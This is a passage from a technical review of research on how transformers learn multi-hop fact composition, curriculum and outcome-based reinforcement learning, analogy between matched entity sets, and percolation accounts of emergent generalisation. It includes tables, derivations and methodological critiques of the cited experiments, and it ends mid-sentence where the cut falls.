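Yao and colleagues then examined a network that had learned the four-hop task. They trained simple classifiers to read the intermediate people from its internal states, and could read all of them only at the last position before the answer. They then used causal tracing at that position, replacing its states with those from questions that differed in one intermediate person. Changing the first person affected the answer most in layer 1, changing the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people in deeper layers. The network's circuit is a longer version of the two-hop circuit, with each lookup in its own part of the network.

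A network that works this way needs more layers for longer chains. The researchers tested shallower networks in the smaller world, with training sets large enough for the 12-layer network to succeed.

| Accuracy with | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

To exceed 90 per cent, the network needed one more layer than the number of hops in each case.

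They also proved that depth must eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops, $k$. In these questions the starting person comes last, so the network reads all the relations before it knows where the chain begins. Attention then has to carry the information about the relations to the last four positions. With $L$ layers, $H$ attention heads per layer, and states of $d$ numbers with $p$ bits each, it can carry at most $4LHdp$ bits. For suitably chosen relations, chains of length $k$ produce more than $2^{k/2}$ different mappings from starting people to answers, and telling these apart takes more than $k/2$ bits. It follows that

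$$L\ge\frac{k}{8pdH}.$$

The proof assumes that the starting person does not affect where the network attends, and its bound is very weak for short chains. For the 12-layer network, with $d$ = 768, $H$ = 12 and 16 bits per number, the bound requires a second layer only for chains of more than about 1.2 million hops. The evidence that four hops need four or five layers comes from the experiment.

Transformers can follow some chains with far fewer layers than links. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) constructs a transformer that follows $k$ links in $\log_2 k + 1$ layers, so eight links take four layers. Each layer after the first joins neighbouring stretches of the chain, doubling their length. This works because the network processes many stretches in parallel, which requires wider internal states as the chain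 grows.

### Easy questions first

A curriculum introduces harder examples in stages. For the four-hop task, Yao and colleagues trained networks first on two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions, and finally four-hop ones. For comparison, they trained other networks for the same total number of steps on the same questions, mixed together from the start. The table gives the smallest multiple of the base budget at which accuracy exceeded 80 per cent, counting only questions of the target length.

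| Task | Target length only | Easy and hard mixed | Easy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hops, smaller world | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 hops, smaller world | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 hops, larger world | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 hops, larger world | 100 | 100 | 5 |

For four hops in the larger world, the curriculum reached 100 per cent accuracy with 100,000 four-hop questions and 132,000 easier ones, instead of the 2 million four-hop questions needed without it. The same 232,000 questions in mixed order gave only 3.7 per cent. The curriculum reduced the growth in required data but did not eliminate it, as the requirement still rose from 2 times the base budget at three hops to 5 times at four.

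The two conditions may differ in more than order. The curriculum runs restarted the learning-rate schedule at every stage, and Lyle and colleagues had triggered generalisation in modular arithmetic just by raising the learning rate. Yao and colleagues did not try restarts with mixed data, but their measurements inside the network do support an effect of order. The layers responsible for the first three lookups all began to affect the answer around step 17,000 without a curriculum, whereas with one the lookups appeared stage by stage, each building on the earlier ones.

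Huang, Nickell and colleagues (*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, 2026) found a similar benefit in pretrained language models. Their prompts list rules about invented properties, and the model must name the next step of a proof in a single pass. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps one must search to see which branch leads to the goal. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights, reached 98 per cent accuracy on lookaheads of up to 256 when the maximum lookahead in training rose by 8 at a time. With the same compute but the full range of difficulties from the start, its accuracy levelled off at about 45 per cent.

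The increases also had to be small. When the maximum lookahead rose by 64 at a time, training stalled at 128. Up to that level, the model could learn without any curriculum, but this took 1.25 to 2.27 times as much computation. Even with small increases, progress slowed at greater lookaheads. Huang, Nickell and colleagues extrapolated a fitted curve to estimate a ceiling of about 324 for this model. For a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, the estimated ceiling was 235, but training had reached only 133.

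### Learning from final answers alone

All these networks learned from examples with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a model instead produces its own output and receives a reward, and training makes the choices in well-rewarded outputs more likely. Developers of language models often reward only the final answer, yet the models learn to write out useful intermediate steps. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied how this happens in a task simple enough for mathematical proof.

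The input lists the arrows of two separate chains of $n$ points in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point. The network has to output the end of the chain that contains the starting point. It outputs one point at a time and stops when it outputs the end of either chain. The reward is 1 for the correct end and 0 for the other, regardless of the points before it.

Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no network of fixed depth can output the correct end immediately for chains of every length. But even a one-layer network can solve the task if it first outputs the points in between. The obvious method is to follow the arrows, but a network that moved back and forth along the correct chain until it reached the end would earn the same reward.

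Training nevertheless favours following the arrows, because a forward step makes the correct end more likely. How much more likely depends on the distance. Suppose, as a simplification, that each step goes forward with probability $q$ and otherwise jumps to a random place, after which both ends are equally likely. From a distance of $m$ steps, the chance of success is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}q^m.$$

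If $q$ rises from 0.80 to 0.81, success from two steps away rises from 82.0 to 82.8 per cent. From 50 steps away, it rises only from 50.0007 to 50.0013 per cent, so training gets almost no signal from the improvement. The same kind of exponent distorts exact-match scores, but here it determines what the network can learn.

Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention can learn efficiently when enough of its training examples are short, but that learning from long examples alone becomes infeasible as the chains grow. If a fixed share $c$ of the training examples start within a fixed distance of the end, a training time of order $n^2/(c\varepsilon^2)$ is enough for every step to go forward with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, even on examples longer than any in training. If every example starts more than some fixed fraction of $n$ away,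 the network's output probabilities change by less than $\varepsilon$ until a time of at least $\varepsilon^2e^{\kappa n}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant.

The proofs assume that the network already goes forward slightly more often than backward and that only its attention weights are trained. Experiments without these simplifications gave similar results. With chains of 12 points, a network trained only on examples of up to four steps solved every test example of up to 11 steps by following the arrows. A network trained on all distances did slightly worse: it got 99.3 per cent of answers correct and solved 94.2 per cent of examples by following the arrows.

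The argument depends on correct intermediate steps making a correct final answer more likely. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) show that training on final answers strengthens only the intermediate choices that do this, and that which choices do depends on the task and on the model's existing skills.

### Checks on language models

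Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained two language models with about 3 billion weights each, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each problem was a shuffled list of equations with 15 variables, each equal to 0 or 1, and the model had to find the value of one of them. Difficulty depended on the length of the longest chain of equations leading to that variable. The reward depended on the final answer and its format. The scores below are for problems at the hardest level, 15, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

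| Difficulty levels in training | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |
| 5, 10 and 15 | 96.8% | not tested |
| 13, 14 and 15 | 52.9% | not tested |

Both models learned the hardest problems better from easier ones than from the hardest problems themselves. The last two rows test whether easy problems help merely by adding variety. Each training set had three levels, with a third of its problems at level 15, but only the set with easier problems worked. The result was similar for a model with 100 million weights that had already learned to solve easier problems step by step. It solved 80.2 per cent of the hardest problems after training on levels 10, 13, 17 and 20, compared with 48.2 per cent after training on levels 17 to 20. This scoring is generous, because a problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts was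 correct.

Hard problems matter too, since training on very easy ones alone also failed in the language-model experiments. These experiments are mainly evidence about which problems allow a model to improve. They do not show step-by-step reasoning developing from nothing, because both 3-billion-weight models had already been through general language training and were prompted to show their reasoning.

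### Gaps in difficulty and sudden jumps

Easy examples can also change the shape of the learning curve. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a transformer that can already carry out single steps and has to learn to combine them, with a reward for the final answer only. They found that the learning signal from problems of length $L$ is roughly proportional to

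$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta),$$

where Δ measures how reliably the network takes the correct next step. The signal is weak when the network is unreliable, because it almost never completes a long problem. It fades again as Δ approaches 1, because little remains to learn.

Suppose that Δ is 0.9 at every length. Problems with 15 steps then give about a third as much signal as problems with 5 steps, so the network can start learning from them before the shorter ones stop being useful. Problems with 45 steps give only 1.5 per cent as much. If the training set jumps straight from 5 steps to 45, the network has to become almost perfect on the short problems before the long ones contribute. By then the short problems provide very little signal, and progress stalls. Once the network begins to earn rewards on the long problems, it masters them quickly.

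In a small experiment, Huang, Wen and colleagues found shorter plateaus when they mixed problems of 5, 15 and 45 steps. When they used only 5 and 35, success on the longer problems stayed near zero. They saw the same contrast when they trained Qwen language models to multiply. When the problem lengths were only a few digits apart, the models improved at longer multiplications one length after another. When the gaps were large, they improved at the next length only after a long plateau and never improved at the longest.

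Huang, Wen and colleagues call these jumps "grokking-like", but the jumps have more in common with loss plateaus because the reward on the training problems also stays flat. A language model's sudden improvement on hard problems during this kind of training may therefore depend on which intermediate problems the developers left out.

### Why mixing is sometimes enough

In the reinforcement-learning experiments, mixing easy and hard examples was enough, provided the gaps in difficulty were not too large. In Yao and colleagues' larger world, mixing hardly helped, and the easy questions had to come first. A likely reason is that a model that writes out its steps uses the same layers for each one, so once it can take a step reliably in short problems, it can repeat that step in long ones. A standard transformer that answers in a single pass performs each lookup in different layers, so two-hop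 questions give it no practice at the third and fourth lookups.

Mixing can work for single-pass networks too, at least in theory. Wang, Nichani and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of methods that resemble gradient descent, learning from $k$-link chains alone requires data or computation that grows exponentially with $k$. In their idealised transformer, adding shorter chains reduces this to polynomial growth, whether they come first or are mixed in with the longer ones. Their network can join stretches it has already learned to follow, which may be why the order matters less.

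If reusing layers makes the difference, a single-pass network that applies the same layers repeatedly should learn longer chains with little extra training. Kohli and colleagues trained such a network with a curriculum, adding the next chain length whenever accuracy on the current one reached 95 per cent. The network took more than 1.3 million steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but only a few thousand steps for each additional hop up to 19. The training set contained 15,000 questions for every chain length, although the number of possible questions grew tenfold with each hop.

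## Analogy between two domains

The Sun is to the planets roughly what the nucleus of an atom is to its electrons. Looking up one stored fact after another cannot produce this comparison, because no chain of facts leads from the Sun to the nucleus. It requires noticing that the Sun and the nucleus have the same place in two similar patterns. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a small version of this problem and trained transformers on it together with two-hop questions, so they could compare the onset of both abilities in a single run.

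Researchers have used paired patterns of this kind for decades. Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on facts about 24 people in two families, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. The network needed around 15,000 passes through the data, according to *Learning to See Analogies* (2020), but could then answer questions left out of its training. *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks* reports that networks trained on analogous tasks commonly develop internal representations that reflect the analogy. Minegishi and colleagues wanted to know when this happens in a transformer and what prevents it.

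### Two sets with the same relations

Suppose one set contains Anna, Ben and Carl, and the other contains Xenia, Yusuf and Zoe. Every ordered pair in the first set has a relation, and the corresponding pair in the second set has the same relation.

| Relation | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| advises | Anna → Ben | Xenia → Yusuf |
| pays | Ben → Anna | Yusuf → Xenia |
| trusts | Anna → Carl | Xenia → Zoe |
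| copies | Carl → Anna | Zoe → Xenia |
| phones | Ben → Carl | Yusuf → Zoe |
| hires | Carl → Ben | Zoe → Yusuf |

The training data also include "Anna, counterpart, Xenia" and "Ben, counterpart, Yusuf", but nothing about Carl's counterpart. In the test, the network has to complete "Carl, counterpart". The answer is Zoe, whose relations to Xenia and Yusuf match Carl's relations to Anna and Ben. A person could also find Zoe by elimination, but training makes this harder for the network, because Zoe is never the right answer after "counterpart" in the training data and each "counterpart" example lowers her score.

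All names and relations in the experiments are arbitrary symbols, and the relations in the first set are random. The default world has 20 entities, 10 in each set, and 10,000 possible relations for the 90 ordered pairs in a set. The training data also contain two-hop questions such as "Anna, advises, phones", whose answer is Carl. Minegishi and colleagues held back 10 per cent of the two-hop questions and 10 per cent of the counterpart facts for testing.

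Their default network has one layer, one attention head and internal states of 128 numbers. They trained it with Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, at a learning rate of 0.0001 and without weight decay. They averaged all their results over three seeds.

### A smooth curve and a late one

The network first fitted its training facts, then learned to answer the held-out two-hop questions, and only later learned to name the missing counterparts. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose smoothly, close behind training accuracy, and the gap between them disappeared in worlds with more entities or relations. Analogy always came later, and its delay grew with the number of entities. Whether reasoning arrived gradually therefore depended on the task, even within a single run.

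The small test makes the analogy curve look more abrupt, though it doesn't explain why the jump comes late. Twenty entities make ten counterpart pairs, so holding out 10 per cent of the pairs leaves one test question. Accuracy in any one run is therefore either 0 or 100 per cent, and it has to jump even if the probability of the right answer rises gradually.

The two-hop test is also easier than the one Wang, Yue and colleagues used. All its questions are held-out combinations, and none requires a never-combined fact. With 10,000 relations to choose from, the same relation also hardly ever occurs twice within a set. In "Anna, advises, phones", the relation "phones" alone narrows the answer to Carl or Zoe, and Anna's name shows which set is meant. The network could therefore skip the first lookup on more than 99 per cent of the questions.

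This shortcut may help explain how a one-layer network can do a task for which Yao and colleagues' networks needed three layers, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With 100 relations, fewer than half of the questions have a second relation that occurs only once per set, yet accuracy still closely followed the training curve.

### What the training data must contain

With only 100 relations, the network never learned to name counterparts, probably because an entity's relations are the only clue to its role, and repeated relations make that clue ambiguous. If the 90 facts in a set draw on 100 relations, about 36 pairs of facts share a relation by chance. With 10,000 relations, the expected number is below one.

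Hiding 90 per cent of the counterpart pairs also prevented analogy. At the default size, this leaves the network with a single example of what "counterpart" means. Hiding more two-hop questions delayed composition but had little effect on analogy, and hiding more counterpart pairs had little effect on composition. When Minegishi and colleagues instead removed a growing share of the atomic facts, composition was largely unaffected, while analogy eventually failed.

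In some settings, such as with 1,000 relations, the network learned to name counterparts and later lost the ability. The probability of the correct answer rose and then gradually fell as training continued, and the two sets became less well aligned inside the network. Weight decay was zero in these runs, so it could not have caused the decline. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that as the network fitted its training data more closely, it disrupted the structure it had needed for analogy, but they did not test this directly. Some networks trained on modular arithmetic also lost their ability to generalise, but in Janati and colleagues' runs the features remained usable.

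Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their standard task is easier than everyday analogy in two ways. A special symbol marks when the network should look for a counterpart, and the two sets match exactly. Everyday analogies rarely come with such a cue, and the domains they connect overlap and match only in part. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers randomly changed more of the relations in the second set. In another variant, they removed the special symbol and gave the network three entities from one set and two from the other, leaving it to supply the third. The network could still learn the task, but its accuracy levelled off lower.

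The network also learned analogy with more than two sets. The researchers divided 100 entities into two, four or five sets, with a separate mapping symbol for each set after the first. The network learned analogy soonest with five sets, probably because each then had only 20 entities.

### Weight decay, width and depth

A weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 made analogy emerge earlier, while a decay of 1, the strongest, prevented analogy but not composition. In modular arithmetic, by contrast, excessive decay kept networks from fitting even their training data. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that small weights alone cannot explain analogy.

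Their decay values are probably not comparable with those for AdamW. Under AdamW, a decay of 0.01 at this learning rate would shrink a weight by only about 0.1 per cent in 1,000 steps, which is hardly enough to change the onset. Ordinary Adam usually adds the decay to the gradient before rescaling the sum, which can shrink weights much faster.

Larger batches generally sped up learning. Too high a learning rate prevented the network from reliably learning analogy and made even composition difficult to learn.

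Wider and deeper networks were consistently better at composition, but not at analogy. Networks with internal states of 64 numbers almost never learned analogy. Those with 128 or 256 learned it more often, but those with 512 had more trouble. Adding layers consistently made networks worse at analogy. Minegishi and colleagues call this inverse scaling, meaning that performance declines as models grow.

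But all these networks used the same learning rate, which had been chosen for a shallow network. The deeper networks also reached high accuracy when the researchers tried several learning rates, so their earlier failures were due to the original learning rate.

The best learning rate often changes with depth. In language-model training at a fixed width of 128, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) found that the best rate varied about threefold between 4 and 512 layers for AdamW and about fourfold for a Muon variant. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) reports such shifts for many optimisers. If an experiment changes a network's size but keeps the learning rate fixed, it therefore cannot show whether a failure comes from the network's inability to learn the task or from an unsuitable learning rate. The learning-rate tests on analogy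 covered depth, so the trouble at width 512 may also come from an unsuitable rate. Manir and Rupa's comparison of depths on modular addition had the same problem.

### The same step for every pair

The network first turns each entity into an embedding, which can be treated as a position in space. Before training, the positions in the two sets of entities are unrelated. At training step 1,000, after the default network had learned analogy, the two sets formed similar shapes, and roughly the same displacement led from each entity in one set to its counterpart in the other.

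A two-dimensional example shows why this is enough. Suppose Anna is at (0, 0), Ben at (2, 0) and Carl at (0, 1), while Xenia is at (1, 1), Yusuf at (3, 1) and Zoe at (1, 2). Training on the pairs Anna–Xenia and Ben–Yusuf teaches the network to add (1, 1). Adding the same step to Carl's position gives (1, 2), which is Zoe's position, even though the training data did not include the pair Carl–Zoe. Zoe is at that position because the network has learned her relations to Xenia and Yusuf.

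The circuit that does this is simple. At the position of the "counterpart" symbol, the attention layer retrieves information about the entity before it. The network then adds the symbol's own vector, $f$, so that for an entity $s$ and its counterpart $t$,

$$h_t\approx h_s+f,$$

where $h$ stands for the vector that represents an entity.

Minegishi and colleagues followed three measures during training. The first was the Dirichlet energy,

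$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if entities $i$ and $j$ are counterparts and 0 otherwise. It is the sum of the squared distances between counterparts. They also measured how strongly the "counterpart" symbol attends to the entity, and how closely the direction from an entity to its counterpart matches $f$.

The energy fell substantially before the probability of the correct answer rose, whereas the other two measures rose together with that probability. This early change makes the energy similar to the progress measures that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition, but one can calculate it without knowing the finished circuit. However, nine of the ten default pairs are in the training data, so much of the fall may only reflect the network learning those pairs.

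Energy is also an imperfect measure of alignment. In the example above, each pair is a squared distance of 2 apart, so the energy is 6 if each pair counts once. A step of (10, 10) instead of (1, 1) would lead to the right counterpart just as reliably, but the energy would be 600. If all six people were at the same point, the energy would be zero, but the network could not tell them apart. Minegishi and colleagues took the measure from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, who had pointed out this last problem.

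The energy also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Minegishi and colleagues found that embeddings can keep growing after accuracy has levelled off, which slightly raises the energy without any loss of ability. The rising energy in the runs that lost analogy is therefore weaker evidence of broken alignment than it seems.

Most of the evidence for this mechanism is correlational, so it does not establish that alignment causes networks to succeed. Alignment and analogy appear together in networks that succeed, and a four-layer network that failed at the default learning rate had no clear alignment.

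### The order of the facts

In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) studied a simpler kind of analogy, for which they could prove when alignment develops. If chairs and sofas are both used for resting, and a sofa is furniture, the network should infer that a chair is furniture too. They proved that a simplified one-layer network trained on all three facts together gives "chair" and "sofa" nearly the same internal representation. What it learns about one then carries over to the other.

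The order of training can prevent this. A network that first learns that both are used for resting, and then that a sofa is furniture, makes the correct inference. A network that learns the use of the sofa last also fits every fact but never aligns the two representations. The table gives the success rates that Xu and colleagues measured.

| Training order | One layer | GPT-2 | Llama-3-1B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-3-8B |
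|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts together | 100% | 100% | 73% | 85% | 84% |
| Category last | 100% | 100% | 86% | 72% | 75% |
| Shared use last | 0% | 0.7% | 53% | 33% | 34% |

The first two networks learned artificial symbols. The other three were language models with general training that were trained further on ordinary sentences. The wrong order considerably weakened their ability but didn't remove it, perhaps because they had already learned something about chairs and sofas. Changing the order changed both alignment and success, so the experiment comes closer to a causal test than measurements on a single training run do, but it still doesn't separate alignment from success.

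Xu and colleagues also showed that a chain of two facts can work like an analogy if the training data include identity statements about the bridge, such as "Michelle is Michelle". GPT-2 answered 99.7 per cent of their two-hop questions correctly with these statements and none without them. The statements help align the form the bridge takes as an answer with the form it takes at the start of the next lookup. These two forms did not match in Fu and colleagues' network. However, Xu and colleagues' questions leave out the first relation, so their test differs from the earlier experiments on composition.

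### A similar pattern across layers

To look for the same mechanism in language models, Minegishi and colleagues gave Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights a puzzle about numbered entities. Entity 1 has relation *a* to entity 2 and relation *b* to entity 3. Entity 6 has relation *a* to entity 4 and relation *b* to entity 7. Given that 1 corresponds to 6, the model has to name the counterpart of 3, which is 7. The irregular numbering prevents it from answering by adding a constant.

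The smaller model gave the correct answer, 7, a probability of 0.74, but this result depended on how the researchers wrote the puzzle. When they used the notation of their small-transformer task, the model gave 6 a higher probability than 7. When they removed the markers around each entity, the probability of 7 fell to 0.09.

In both Gemma models, the energy fell in the later layers while the probability of the correct answer rose. Llama models showed the same pattern. With more entities, the probability peaked in later layers. In the larger Gemma model, the energy also fell before the probability rose on E-KAR, a set of analogy questions in ordinary language. These measurements compare layers within a finished model. They are evidence of a similar mechanism, but they don't show when the ability developed during training or whether it developed suddenly.

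An aligned representation also does not guarantee that a model can use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open models long sequences of words that followed paths on an invisible grid. The models' internal states came to reflect the grid. But when the models had to infer a rule such as "move two squares down" from examples and apply it, accuracy was only about 40 per cent on the smaller grid, and they did poorly on most other versions of the task. Some models exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

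Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *The Curious Case of Analogies* by changing what happens inside a model. They used analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", keeping only those for which the model knew both facts. Accuracy dropped when they stopped the last position from drawing on "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle and upper layers. For analogies that the model got wrong, replacing the first pair with one from an analogy it got right changed its behaviour in up to 38.4 per cent of cases. Altering internal states to help information pass between the two pairs produced the correct answer in up to 38.1 per cent of the remaining cases. Some of the failures therefore arose because the model had the information it needed but did not apply the relation to the new entity.

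## A formal language and the threshold at which concepts connect

A network can use shared properties to identify entities of the same kind, much as it used shared relations to match entities in the analogy task. If training sentences describe both nurses and pilots as shy, and pilots as married, then "married" probably suits nurses too, even if "nurses" and "married" never occur together. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on an artificial language to find out when it starts to make such inferences. They explain the timing with percolation, a theory from physics about how separate clusters join up.

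### A language with kinds of things

The language has a grammar and a set of type constraints, which determine which words can be combined. Suppose it contains two classes, people (nurse, pilot) and appliances (kettle, lamp). "Nurse is shy" is a valid sentence. "Kettle is shy" follows the grammar but breaks a type constraint, and "is shy nurse" breaks the grammar. Descriptive sentences, such as "nurse is shy", give an entity a property. Relative sentences, such as "nurse walks to kettle", join two entities with a verb, and each verb can take only certain subjects and objects.

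The real language uses arbitrary symbols, with 900 entities and 18,000 properties divided equally among ten classes. Any of the 1,800 properties in a class can describe any of its 90 entities, but the training sentences pair each entity with only 15 per cent of those properties.

The researchers trained the two-layer network with Adam for up to 100,000 steps, using 128 new examples per step. In 80 per cent of the examples, the network had to write a sentence freely; in 10 per cent, it had to put scrambled words in order; and in 10 per cent, it had to write a sentence containing given words. A parser checked the grammar of its sentences, and separate type checks covered descriptive and relative sentences. For unscrambling, the researchers counted both completely correct sentences and single words in the right place. They averaged all results over three seeds.

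### Grammar, then verbs, then properties

The network learned the grammar first. After about 100 steps, it began to write grammatical sentences and to put a larger share of words in the right place, but it was still poor at unscrambling whole sentences.

Around step 1,000, the network's score on relative type checks rose from almost zero to almost perfect. The loss fell sharply on all three tasks, and soon afterwards it became much better at unscrambling and at using given words. This gain came from relative sentences. The score on descriptive type checks stayed just above the 10 per cent expected from random choice among ten classes.

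The descriptive score began to climb around step 10,000, without a jump, and eventually reached 30 to 35 per cent, so most descriptive sentences still contained a property from the wrong class. The score grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so it rose fastest at the start and then slowed. The losses for unscrambling and for using given words dipped only slightly.

Lubana and colleagues call an ability emergent if performance improves discontinuously, several tasks improve together, and the improvement coincides with the model learning some regularity in the data. The change at step 1,000 meets all three conditions. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain it, because the loss dropped too. The change at step 10,000 hardly meets the first condition. It fits better with the definition in an earlier version of the paper (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024), which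 required only "nonlinear" improvement.

They also object to some of the smooth measures that Schaeffer and colleagues proposed. Counting wrong digits gives 22 and 11 the same score as answers to 10 + 11, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21. Such a measure can rise smoothly without showing progress on the task.

### Memorised pairs or a learned class?

A rising descriptive score could mean that the network was memorising more pairs. Lubana and colleagues estimate that memorising alone would give about 15 per cent at step 10,000 and 20 per cent at best, well below the later scores. But by their own formula, a network that had memorised every training pair would reach 25 per cent. The limit also makes little sense for free writing, because a network could pass every check by writing only memorised pairs.

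The earlier version contains better evidence. Lubana and colleagues measured the probability the network assigned to four sets of sentences: those with pairs from the training data, with any valid pair, with words that break the type constraints, and with scrambled grammar. While the network was learning the grammar, the first three sets became more probable. Then the first two suddenly became more probable still, and the third much less so. By the end, sentences with any valid pair were only slightly less probable than those with training pairs, although most valid pairs never occur in training, so the network had evidently learned something like the classes. Part of the contrast may come from verbs, since the sets also included relative sentences.

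The attention patterns changed in a similar order. Around step 1,000, each position began to draw on only a few others. In relative sentences, the pattern had largely settled by step 5,000, with the object drawing heavily on the verb before it. In descriptive sentences, the property drew strongly on the subject only after about step 30,000, well after the descriptive score had begun to rise. These patterns are averages over 100 sentences of each kind. The researchers didn't alter them to test whether they caused the gains.

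### When the links join up

Percolation applies here to a graph that links an entity to a property whenever a training sentence has paired them. The links nurse–shy, pilot–shy and pilot–married form a path from "nurse" to "married", so the training data contain indirect evidence that this pair is valid. No path leads from "nurse" to "rusty", because no property belongs to both classes. In the theory, the network can infer every pair that a path connects, however long the path is.

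With few links, most clusters are tiny. As links accumulate at random, the clusters merge, and above a critical density one of them takes in a sizeable share of all entities and properties. To find this density, take $n$ entities and $m$ properties, and let each pair have a link with probability $p$. Start from a property. It has about $pn$ links to entities, and each of those has about $pm$ links to further properties, so two steps along the links multiply the number of properties reached by about $p^2nm$. If this number is below 1, the search soon dies out. If it is above 1, the search can keep growing. The critical density is therefore

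$$p_c\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

With 100 entities and 400 properties there are 40,000 possible pairs, so the critical density is $1/\sqrt{40{,}000} = 1/200$, or 0.5 per cent. At that density 200 pairs are linked, which gives an average of two links per entity and half a link per property.

The largest cluster grows gradually as the density rises past this value, rather than taking in most items at once. The table shows this growth, calculated from the formulas for a very large random graph with the same average number of links per item. The last column gives the share of all pairs that the cluster connects.

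| Links | Density | Entities in the cluster | Properties in the cluster | Pairs connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 300 | 0.75% | 71% | 41% | 29% |
| 400 | 1% | 91% | 60% | 54% |
| 800 | 2% | almost 100% | 86% | 86% |

Like the ratio φ for combined facts, the density of links measures how much the training examples overlap. Percolation theory predicts that the curve bends at the critical density and then rises steadily, and the descriptive score roughly followed this pattern.

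### How far the onset moves

The number of links at the critical density is $p_c\,nm=\sqrt{nm}$. If training adds links at a steady rate, the onset should be proportional to $\sqrt{nm}$. Lubana and colleagues kept the number of entities fixed and varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800, a factor of 2.6, so the onset should take 1.6 times as long with the most properties as with the fewest.

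To measure the shift, they divided the number of training steps by a power of the number of properties, and looked for the exponent that made the curves for different languages line up. The theory predicts an exponent of 0.5.

| Measure | Exponent | Implied delay over the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Relative type checks | 0 | none |
| Descriptive type checks in free writing | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| Probability of a valid property in free writing | 0.5 to 1 | 1.6 to 2.6 times |
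| Accuracy in unscrambling descriptive sentences | 1.5 | 4.2 times |
| Log-probability of the correct unscrambled sentence | 2 | 6.9 times |

The match is good for descriptive type checks, and the exponent stayed at 0.5 when the researchers doubled the number of entities or reduced the number of classes to two. For the probability of a valid property, Lubana and colleagues consider 0.5 the better value within the range. But a 1.6-fold delay shifts a curve by only 4 per cent of the width of a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 100,000, and judging how well curves line up is not very precise. The researchers also had to rescale the vertical axis for some measures. They could locate the bend with a standard curve fit only for unscrambling, where the fit gave an exponent of 1.4.

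Unscrambling does not follow the theory. Its exponent rose from 1.5 to about 2 when the number of entities doubled, and Lubana and colleagues do not explain why. They suggest that the network also needs time to learn the circuit for unscrambling. Another possible reason is that the test hardly depends on classes. In most short descriptive sentences, the parts of speech alone determine word order, so the network can unscramble "shy is nurse" without knowing whether nurses can be shy. The onset may then depend mainly on how long the network takes to learn thousands of property words.

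### Is a connected training set enough?

The formula for the critical density is a mathematical result about random graphs, but the idea that the network begins to generalise at this density is a hypothesis. Lubana and colleagues call their theory "qualitative" in *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis* (2024), a workshop version of the work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) goes further and describes a model in which a capability appears if and only if the graph of learned regularities percolates.

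The experiment provides evidence that reaching the critical density is not sufficient. Each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so its critical number of links is $\sqrt{162{,}000}$, or about 400, and the total for all ten classes is about 4,000. Roughly a quarter of the sentences, or 32 per step, are descriptive, so the training data reach the critical density after only about 130 steps, when the network has barely begun to learn the grammar. By step 10,000 they contain over 40 times as many links as the theory requires.

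One remedy is to count a link only after the pair has appeared several times in training. In their estimate of memorisation, Lubana and colleagues assume that it requires at least four exposures. With four, the critical density comes at about step 7,300, close to the observed onset. But this also changes the predicted shift, because each pair recurs less often in a language with more properties, so four exposures take longer to accumulate. Over the range of the experiment, the onset should then come 2.3 times later, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.85 instead of 0.5. This overstates the shift in descriptive type checks. The simple model predicts the shift but not the step at which the onset occurs.

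Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, also found that a single connection is not enough. They trained an eight-layer transformer on two-hop questions made of three symbols, with a separate random lookup table for each hop. A network can treat two opening pairs of symbols as interchangeable if they lead to the same answers whenever the third symbol is the same. A test question counts as covered if a series of such swaps connects it to a training example.

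With 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples were enough to cover every held-out combination, but accuracy became complete only near 20,000. Questions with more evidence for the necessary swaps improved sooner. Chang and colleagues proved that if each swap needs $k$ shared contexts as evidence, the number of examples must grow with the number of symbols $n$ roughly as

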